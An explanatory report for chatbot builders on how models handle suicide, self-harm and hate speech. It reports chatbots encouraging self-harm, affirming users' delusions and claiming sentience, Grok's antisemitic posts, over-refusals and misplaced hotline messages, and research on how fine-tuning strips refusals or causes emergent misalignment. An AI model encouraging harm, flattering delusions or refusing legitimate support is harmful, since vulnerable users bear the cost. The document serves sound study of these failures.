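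Unlike K-Bench's patients, who want to discuss their problems, this user wants help with dinner. People who use a homework or recipe app are more like this user, so K-Bench's high scores are less reassuring for the builders of those apps.

### Whether long conversations weaken the safeguards

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, but didn't explain why.

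Later research partly supports this. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment by Kalinich and colleagues, who inserted suicidal statements into therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. Models flagged the statements less reliably the later they appeared.

But the conversations in the Oxford experiment by Peart and colleagues were equally long in both versions. When all five signs appeared together at the end, between 94% and 100% of each model's replies still suggested some support, so 21 messages of small talk had not weakened the safeguards. Spreading out the signs caused the drop in support. For conversations of this length, OpenAI's explanation is incomplete, because a model can keep its training intact and still fail to add up several weak signs.

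OpenAI has reported progress since then. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it announced that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, though it gave no starting rate. The Oxford group tested GPT-5.5 through the API a month or two later. Its findings and OpenAI's can both be right, because OpenAI concentrated on acute danger and the Oxford group deliberately tested conversations that stopped short of it. The API model may also have lacked some of the improvements OpenAI made to ChatGPT.

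An added safety system might help. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested one that tracks risk across a conversation, and found no significant drop in performance from conversations of up to 10 turns to those of 11 to 18. It included too few longer conversations to show much about them. People who get into serious trouble with a chatbot may exchange thousands of messages over weeks, and none of these experiments tested anything nearly that long.

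### Requests that look innocent

In one of the messages that Moore and colleagues wrote in 2025, a user says they have lost their job and then asks a factual question about their city. The question is harmless on its own but not after the bad news, as in OpenAI's own example of a user who has lost a job. In one reply, GPT-4o expressed sympathy and recommended a mental health professional, but still answered the question.

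Models also miss hints that require knowledge of a particular culture. Peart and colleagues cite 15-turn simulations by Wei and colleagues in which the user mentions plans or purchases that people in some countries would recognise as signs of suicidal intent. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8% of its responses and GPT-5 in 42%.

A user can also supply an innocent reason that the model has no means of checking, such as research for a novel or a school project. Stamatis and colleagues tested one such reason by adding "This is for a presentation" to requests about self-harm and eating disorders. These are the shares of replies they counted as harmful:

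| Request | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Self-harm, "for a presentation" | 13% | 54% | 23% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Eating disorders, "for a presentation" | 34% | 83% | 52% |

Saying the request was for a presentation made GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 much less careful about eating disorders, but did not have this effect on GPT-5.2. A fictional frame might have a different effect, since a story gives the model a reason to include vivid detail. In a separate test, where the user keeps reframing a request for suicide or self-harm methods over several messages, the same three models resisted nearly every attempt. They also responded correctly to almost all of a set of plainly unsafe requests. These older tests are now too easy to show differences between current models.

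All three models handled eating disorders worse than self-harm, with or without the excuse. OpenAI's own tests for teenagers found a similar weakness. The likely reason is that people often ask harmless questions about food, weight and exercise, more often than they ask harmless questions related to self-harm, and an answer that suits most of them can be dangerous for someone with anorexia. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test that clinicians helped to design, includes eating disorders alongside suicide, psychosis and drug use in its criteria for conversations with adolescents.

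### Agreement with delusional or hopeless thinking

A chatbot can do harm without giving any information. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a model label them and checked a sample of 560 by hand.

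More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about a fifth the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. Users disclosed suicidal thoughts in 69 confirmed messages. The chatbots often responded by acknowledging the users' feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

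The researchers chose these 19 people because something had gone wrong, so their figures can't show how often that happens. Conversations lasted longer after the user or the chatbot expressed affection, but the logs don't show why. A chatbot's affection may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may invite it.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested for the same kind of harm with simulated users. It gave each user one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims, and ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if a grading model flagged a clinically relevant failure by the chatbot. The median length was eight turns, which implies that at least half the conversations ended in failure. The simulated users were designed to provoke failures, so ordinary conversations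 should go better.

### What happens when the user turns down help

Chatbots now almost always recommend help when someone mentions suicide outright. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 and found that the first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of 2,550 conversations. The simulated user then kept declining help until the chatbot stopped offering it or the user had declined ten times.

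Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the user's first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through almost all ten refusals. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers, and when the user preferred to keep talking to the chatbot, it replied that it was "not going anywhere". It still asked whether the user was safe, as the Claude models did in nearly every reply at this stage, but it no longer recommended outside help.

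Among the 17 chatbots, those that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is odd because training is supposed to discourage emotional reliance. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner.

Persistence alone isn't clearly better. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in under 1% of its replies. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the person from getting it, the question a trained volunteer would probably ask. Nobody has yet tested which approach leads more people to accept help.

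### How many people a small error rate affects

*OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT gave 1% of them one harmful answer, that would be 12,000 people a week, and at 0.1% it would be 1,200.

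The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI was trying to detect something rare. If its system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the users who had shown no such signs, it would add about 800,000 people to the total. OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improve. The estimate also undercounts, because the 0.15% covers explicit signs and leaves out people who only hint, whom the models handle worst. When OpenAI counted messages instead of users, it included implicit signs and arrived at 0.05% of all messages.

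Much smaller products can expect such users too. If a study app's 20,000 weekly users behaved like ChatGPT's, about 30 of them would show explicit signs each week.

### Refusals and hotline numbers for people who wanted support

The same tests also found the opposite error. Two of McBain's questions are requests for advice about suicidal thoughts. Grok answered them directly every time through the API in 2026, but in its app it answered neither directly in 200 tries. In one of the deflections that Cantor and colleagues quote, an unnamed chatbot apologises that it cannot help with requests related to self-harm and points to an organisation's website.

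Ash, Slingshot's chatbot, looks very safe in the company's study because it answered none of the high-risk questions directly. But it also directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions, which ask about things like national statistics. It directly answered 27% of the low-risk questions, which include how to help a suicidal friend and where to find good resources online, so someone worried about a friend might reasonably prefer a less cautious chatbot.

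Crisis messages can interrupt treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested models in exercises from prolonged exposure, a therapy in which patients revisit a traumatic memory to learn that they can bear the distress. It flagged 274 replies that inserted hotline numbers or emergency advice where this was clinically inappropriate. Gemini wrote 139 of them and Claude Sonnet wrote two. The paper attributes these replies to safety training, but the wide gap between models suggests that training can also teach a model to tell therapy from an emergency.

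Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' average rating was 3.6, slightly below neutral, and professionals' was 4.1, slightly above. Both groups thought the long-term effects were better than the immediate ones, so a refusal that hurts at the time may sometimes be right. The sample was small, and most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, which probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. The participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a crisis, keep a supportive tone when they refuse, and suggest resources that fit the person.

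*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that chatbots which avoid liability by refusing to engage with people in crisis miss a chance to help them. Several of its authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which has an interest in chatbots being allowed to offer that help. The criticism is still fair, because someone who messages a chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else to ask.

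### Evidence that chatbots help some people

In a late-2025 survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Peart and colleagues report that two-thirds of those users found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. These are self-reports, and respondents can't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

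An earlier survey covered 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app that then ran on GPT-3. Three percent, about 30 people, said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Elbarbary and colleagues consider this survey at high risk of bias. They have more confidence in a small randomised trial in hospital emergency departments, where a chatbot built for suicidal patients improved their care. They also cite a study of 29 commercial mental health chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a suicidal crisis.

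In the trial most often cited for general therapy, Therabot, a chatbot trained on mental health conversations, reduced symptoms of several common conditions compared with being on a waiting list. The trial has limited relevance to self-harm because, as Moore and colleagues noted in a 2025 paper, its researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent.

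Slingshot's audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash is closer to ordinary use. Ash has a separate classifier to detect suicide and self-harm. Clinicians found 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, and in 77 of them the model itself had given the user crisis resources. One user had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which the model recognised but the classifier missed. The clinicians reviewed only conversations that another model had picked out, so the classifier may have missed others.

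In one of the three remaining conversations, Ash talked a user out of self-harm without mentioning a hotline, which the study counted as a lapse. The user later left feedback saying the urge had gone.

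## How prompts and fine-tuning weaken the training

Most of the tests described so far examined models as their providers released them, but application builders usually change something. They may give the model a personality, train it on their own examples or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, and each of these changes can make it worse at handling hate and self-harm. Some people remove safety training deliberately, but builders have more reason to worry about weakening it by accident, because they may not notice.

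### Grok's antisemitic posts

A change of instructions can be enough to make a trained model produce hateful content. For about 16 hours on 7 and 8 July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in replies to users on X, at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and published an explanation on 12 July. An update to the software around Grok had brought some discarded instructions back into use, but xAI hadn't retrained the model. The company experimented with the instructions to find out which had caused the posts.

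According to xAI, three instructions led Grok to ignore its "core values" for the sake of an engaging reply, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

The three lines contain no mention of Jews and no request for hate. The last two could appear in the system prompt of almost any conversational product, and a builder who wrote them would probably not think of them as safety settings.

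xAI left a good deal unexplained. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one widely shared exchange Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted post to echo. xAI also didn't blame the line about politically incorrect claims that it removed from Grok's published prompt that week. And it said that the fault was independent of the underlying model, which is hard to accept entirely, since a model with firm training against hate should have refused to match the tone of a hateful thread. When ADL began its comparison of six chatbots a month later, Grok still came last, so weak training was probably part of the cause. Running the same instructions on another company's model would have helped to settle this, but xAI reported no such test.

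### Companion personas

A companion app depends on its persona. The system prompt typically asks for warmth and loyalty, and tells the model to stay in character.

In 2023, Ameet Deshpande and colleagues used the system prompt to make ChatGPT speak as various well-known people, and scored the toxicity of its output with the Perspective API. Some personas made the output up to six times as toxic. That model is long out of date, and few companion apps imitate the dictators and boxers used in the study, so the result mainly shows that a persona can override a model's training against toxic output.

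A 2025 experiment by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher is closer to what companion apps do. They fine-tuned five models to answer more warmly. The warmer versions had factual error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and more often agreed with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a builder who checked only those would have missed the change. The researchers didn't measure answers about suicide, but agreeing with a sad person's mistaken beliefs resembles the fault that Anthropic's reviewers found in Claude, which sometimes validated users' reasons for avoiding help.

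### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Builders fine-tune a model to give it a house style, a fixed format or skill at a particular task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affects refusals, soon after OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one test, they fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst grade rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 31.8% afterwards. For Meta's Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

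Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell to 21.8% with 250 examples and was 22.1% with 1,000. The researchers warned that a company fine-tuning a model for a school tutoring app "should not simply rely on the original safety of the model".

The damage was consistently greatest for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so these averages may overstate the effect on requests about hate and self-harm.

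The finding has held up in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, the study's threshold for weakened refusals. The table covers the seven models they tested most fully, with 15 versions of each. They trained these versions with LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

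| Model | Harmful requests answered before | After, in versions with weakened refusals | Versions weakened (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 9 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13–36% | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 9 |

Only 1,600 training examples were enough to weaken the models' safety training. Adjusting all the weights of two of the models did more damage, and one version of Llama-3.1-8B then answered 84% of the harmful requests.

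The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions, and training on a set of general coding instructions did so in 15 of 21. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly didn't weaken refusals, though the maths problems raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the same maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, which kept refusing after maths training in the other study, so builders can't assume that a narrow technical dataset is safe. The two groups may have used different training settings. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that larger training steps and smaller batches generally do more harm.

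Chance also affects the results. Cao's team trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. The three results typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to see whether a safety score still holds after a change of seed or a little more training. A builder who retrains a model every month therefore needs to test it each time, even if the data and settings stay the same.

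### Why refusals are easy to lose

The best-known explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with a short refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model could already continue a refusal without safety training, because people in ordinary text who refuse a request seldom go on to fulfil it.

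The researchers also compared the two versions token by token on harmful text. The gap between their predictions, measured by KL divergence, was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. In supervised fine-tuning, nobody naturally writes an example response that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful response, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one.

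In nearly all of a builder's training examples, the response begins by doing what the user asked. If refusal depends on a response's opening words, training on these examples weakens it where it is most vulnerable. This fits the finding that instruction data weakens safety training more than maths problems do, although it doesn't explain the OLMo results.

Some newer training has a stronger effect later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly the training suppresses unsafe text at each point in an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. The 2024 evidence may also apply less well to current commercial models, because a model trained on safe completions often gives a partial answer without opening with a stock refusal.

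### What the model still recognises

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, the evidence suggests it is more likely to have detected the harm and answered anyway than to have lost the ability to detect it.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether a model's internal state shows that a conversation is harmful when the model is partway through an answer. They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the model as input. The probe did fairly poorly when applied at the last word the model had written. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and applied the probe there instead, it told harmful conversations from harmless ones more than 99.5% of the time in models from several companies. The distinction became clearer as the answer grew longer.

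So the 2024 hypothesis seems right about how the model behaves but not about what information it has. The model has enough information to stop, and inserting the marker often makes it switch to refusing, with no further training.

Cao and colleagues found much the same after fine-tuning. They fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including those that answered most of the harmful ones. But at the last token before the answer starts, the probe typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The more a version's refusals had weakened, the more its harmful requests resembled harmless ones at that token.

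*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes this as a broken connection between recognising harm and refusing, and argues that the lost safety can therefore be recovered. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same break in models that take speech as input.

This is encouraging, but finding information with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it. The probes were also much weaker on requests from unfamiliar sources. With their original settings, probes reading the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from these sources, even in models that hadn't been fine-tuned. A builder running an open-weight model could use a probe as an extra alarm, but one who uses an API normally can't see the model's internal state.

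### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give hateful or harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this effect, which they first reported in 2025, emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment on the flaws. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its answers sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, violent advice or praise for Nazi ideology.

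After fine-tuning, emergent misalignment appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight selected questions, compared with none before, and in about 50% of GPT-4.1's. It was nearly absent in weaker models. The eight questions make it look more common than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

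The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a builder who tested only for refusals could miss the broad effect. The effect also seems to depend on the intention implied by the training data. It largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. Inside GPT-4o, they found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*,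 traced similar patterns in open-weight models to web text about villains and domination. The model seems to have learned from stories what sort of character deliberately gives bad advice, and then to act like that character in other contexts.

The effect on hateful output depends on the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and scored several kinds of behaviour separately. In the selected results below, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

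| Model | Abusive and toxic content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two newest models barely changed, which may be good news. However, Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design left much of it out of reach of the LoRA training, so a different method might have affected it more. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its poor result.

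The usual eight questions did not detect all the damage from fine-tuning on insecure code. Averaged over the eight models, the fine-tuning produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the same scale. That increase matters to builders whose products make judgements about people.

Most builders are unlikely to cause emergent misalignment by accident. When Domingues's team trained on the same prompts with good answers, the effect was close to zero. In OpenAI's experiments, training on errors written by real people produced broad misalignment only if the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The OpenAI researchers also reversed the effect of training on insecure code with about 200 good examples. Builders are more likely to cause a loss of refusals by accident, because even good data can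 cause it.

### What fine-tuning services check

Providers that fine-tune models for customers can inspect both the training data and the finished model. In early 2025, Microsoft screened training data on its Azure service for harmful content, including hate, self-harm and violence, and stopped the job if it found too much. It then tested the finished model for harmful answers before the customer could use it.

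The second check is more useful here. Alpaca contains little that a content filter would flag, yet training on it weakened refusals in every model Cao's team tried. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and filtered out any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the rest could still pass on the misalignment. Builders who use one model to write training data for another should therefore test the second model as well as read the data.

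OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but its general guide to them doesn't give the categories or the pass mark. The checks can also be too strict. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a builder complained that their harmless-sounding dataset about planning data analysis had started to fail after passing before. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

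Fewer builders will face these checks. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. Existing customers could keep training models for some months, and their fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models. In June 2026 the guide listed only GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning. Builders who still want to fine-tune may turn to open-weight models, where they have to do the checking themselves.

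Builders also need to know which version of a model they are starting from. Cisco built its cybersecurity chatbot from a base model that couldn't yet hold a conversation, so Cisco had to do the post-training itself (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*). A builder who does the same can't count on the refusals in Meta's finished chat model.

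### Compressed models

People who run open-weight models often compress them first. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Another method, pruning, removes some of the weights.

In 2024, Junyuan Hong and colleagues measured how compressing models affects several kinds of trustworthiness, including toxicity and stereotyping. Models with 4-bit weights behaved much like the originals, but models with 3-bit weights were significantly worse, as were models with half their weights pruned. These were older models, and the tests didn't cover supportive conversations about self-harm, so a builder can treat moderate quantisation as a fairly small risk for toxicity and an unknown risk for self-harm.

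One company may fine-tune a downloaded model, another may compress it, and a third may write the system prompt. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each company usually sees only the part it controls, and that the parts can interact. Changes that each do little harm when tested alone may do more in combination, and only a test of the finished product would detect the combined effect.

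## What application builders inherit and what they add themselves

Builders who use a model as released avoid the damage that fine-tuning can do. They get the trained behaviour, plus any filters the provider or hosting company has switched on. Those filters vary widely. The table compares four large services with a downloaded model. Of the four services, only Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, lists a self-harm filter in its documentation as on by default.

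| Route | Trained behaviour | Filters on by default | Filters the builder can add | Crisis referral | Protections for minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Yes | Checks for risks such as biology and hacking; none listed for hate or self-harm | Free moderation endpoint | Only what the model writes | Trained into newer models, which need to know the user's age |
| Claude API | Yes | Classifiers, none named for hate or self-harm | Extra filters, on request | Only what the model writes | Anthropic may supply a child-safety prompt |
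| Gemini API | Yes | Core harms only, such as child exploitation | Hate, harassment and three others; none for self-harm | Only what the model writes | Content that endangers children is always blocked |
| Azure OpenAI | Yes | Hate and self-harm, at medium severity | Stricter or looser settings | What the model writes, if the filter lets the message through | No age setting among the default filters |
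| Downloaded open-weight model | Yes, unless someone has trained it away | None | Any classifier the builder runs | Only what the model writes | None beyond the training |

### Filters that builders have to turn on

Google leaves the Gemini API's adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's *Safety settings* gives the model's "inherent safety" as the reason, so both Google and the builders who keep the default are relying on Google's training of the model. Gemini has the same default on Google Cloud, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

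Google lets builders turn on filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempted jailbreaks, but none specifically for self-harm. The dangerous content filter covers text that promotes or enables dangerous activities. It might block instructions for self-harm but miss a student who writes "I don't want to be here any more", because that message doesn't promote or enable anything. Google also has protections that nobody can turn off, and its *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of what they cover.

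In 2025, the hate filter's definition included rude and profane text. The definition is now narrower and covers content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes, so a builder who wants to allow swearing should no longer have to weaken the protection against hate.

The Gemini API blocks text based on how likely it is to be harmful, not how serious the harm would be. In Google's example, a filter might rate "The robot punched me" as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. An indirect hint at suicide can likewise be very serious and still get a low probability score. On Google Cloud, the default method uses both probability and severity.

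OpenAI's free moderation endpoint is more detailed, with 13 categories. Three cover self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, statements by people who are hurting themselves or intend to, and instructions. Separate scores help because a builder will probably want to show a helpline to someone who states an intention and withhold an answer that contains instructions. Hate and harassment each have a general category and one for threats. Hateful remarks about an unprotected group, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, count as harassment.

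The endpoint accepts text and images but not speech, so the maker of a voice app has to transcribe the conversation first. It checks images for self-harm but not for hate, so a racist cartoon uploaded without text will get a hate score of zero.

Builders can request moderation scores along with a model's answer, but OpenAI returns the scores only when the whole answer is ready. Many apps stream answers, showing each word as the model produces it, so the user may have read the answer before the scores arrive. A refusal or a supportive reply can also trigger a flag because it discusses self-harm, so an app that deletes every flagged answer will delete some good ones.

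OpenAI reported that the September 2024 version of its moderation model was more accurate than the previous one across forty languages. Shan and Yang's results for Southeast Asian languages are still a good reason to test it in the languages an app's users write in.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that some classifiers are always on in the Claude API. *Refusals and fallback* lists their categories: hacking, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and "general harms", which covers everything else in the usage policy. The usage policy forbids hateful and pro-suicide content, so the last category may include both, but Anthropic doesn't specify. Builders can also ask Anthropic for extra safety filters, which are free, according to *API Safeguards Tools*. In an earlier version of that page, Anthropic also advised running a moderation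 service on every user's message before it reached Claude.

When one of Claude's built-in classifiers declines a request, the builder's software receives a successful response marked as a refusal. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the response is empty, and an app that checks only for errors could show the user a blank reply.

### Azure's default filters

Azure's filters check both the user's message and the model's answer, and by default they block anything of medium or high severity. Microsoft publishes definitions of each level, and the table gives some examples from them.

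| Severity | Hate | Self-harm | By default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Terms used in education or history | Official statistics, medical information | Allowed |
| Low | Slurs quoted in research or the media; stereotypes | Suicide in fiction; someone seeking professional help | Allowed |
| Medium | Demeaning or dehumanising a group; Holocaust denial | Wishes or fantasies about suicide; asking how to self-harm | Blocked |
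| High | Calls for violence against a group; extremist recruitment | Methods of suicide; glorifying it | Blocked |

A message from someone who says they wish they were dead therefore falls into the medium level, and Azure blocks it and returns an error code. OpenAI trained the model to keep talking to this person, but the block prevents it from replying. If the builder hasn't planned for that code, the user may see "Something went wrong. Please try again." A builder who keeps the default needs to recognise a self-harm block and show a supportive message with helplines.

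Low and medium severity are also hard to tell apart, because Microsoft lists personal experiences of self-harm under both. A message in which a user describes last month's relapse while asking for help could be rated as either.

The filter causes trouble for professionals too. Therapists' notes routinely record whether a patient has suicidal wishes, so a company that transcribes therapy sessions could find its most important notes blocked. A moderation tool would have a similar problem with posts that dehumanise an ethnic group, even though OpenAI's rules let the model read and label them. Microsoft rates historical references to genocide as medium-severity violence even when they don't endorse it, so the filter could block a history lesson. Builders can change all these settings, but first they have to find out that the filter is causing the problem.

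Microsoft trained and tested the text filters for these categories in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages.

### Anthropic's protocol stops at its own app

Companies that build on Claude get only part of Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm. They inherit the supportive behaviour that Anthropic trained into the model, but the automated detection and the helpline banner are features of the consumer app.

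The detection looks for users who say they are suicidal, users who want to help somebody else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. The banner offers services chosen for the user's location by ThroughLine, a company that keeps a verified list of helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic also has staff procedures for warnings that arrive another way, such as a report from another user. These include judging how specific and how imminent the risk is.

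A builder who wants the same protection needs a detector, an up-to-date list of helplines, someone to read reports, and a system prompt like the one in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic used that prompt to address most of the decline in how well Claude Fable 5 handled self-harm.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the prompts in full, so a builder could copy the relevant passages. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 instructs Claude to give no numbers or targets for diet or exercise once a user shows signs of disordered eating, even to encourage healthier habits, and this applies to the rest of the conversation. The prompt also names a helpline that Claude should no longer recommend because the number has been disconnected.

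Copying these instructions has risks, though. Anthropic wrote some of them to correct faults in particular Claude models, and another company's model may have different ones. The April version also told Claude to avoid asking safety assessment questions in a suspected crisis. This may suit a chatbot that can show a banner at the same moment, but in an app without one it could discourage the model from finding out whether someone is in immediate danger, which was already the weak point of the chatbots in K-Bench.

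According to the prompt, Anthropic may also attach a reminder to a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions in a long conversation. A builder whose users talk for hours could write a similar reminder and have the app insert it every twenty messages or so.

### Products for children and teenagers

Both OpenAI and Anthropic expect builders to do more when their users are minors. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires builders to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and age-appropriate. Its examples include content filters, monitoring, a way to escalate high-risk conversations and, where appropriate, age checks. OpenAI also recommends its latest flagship models for these products. This conflicts with the usual reason for choosing a smaller model, which is to save money.

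Anthropic has a similar list and requires builders to tell young users that they are talking to an AI. It may provide a child-safety system prompt, but warns that such measures are "not infallible" and should supplement the builder's own. Both companies may check whether builders comply and end access for those who repeatedly don't.

OpenAI has also published sample safety policies for teenagers, which builders can use with its open-weight classifier gpt-oss-safeguard. The classifier judges text against a written policy, so builders can adapt the rules without training a model. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and argues that developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own products.

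### What builders do in practice

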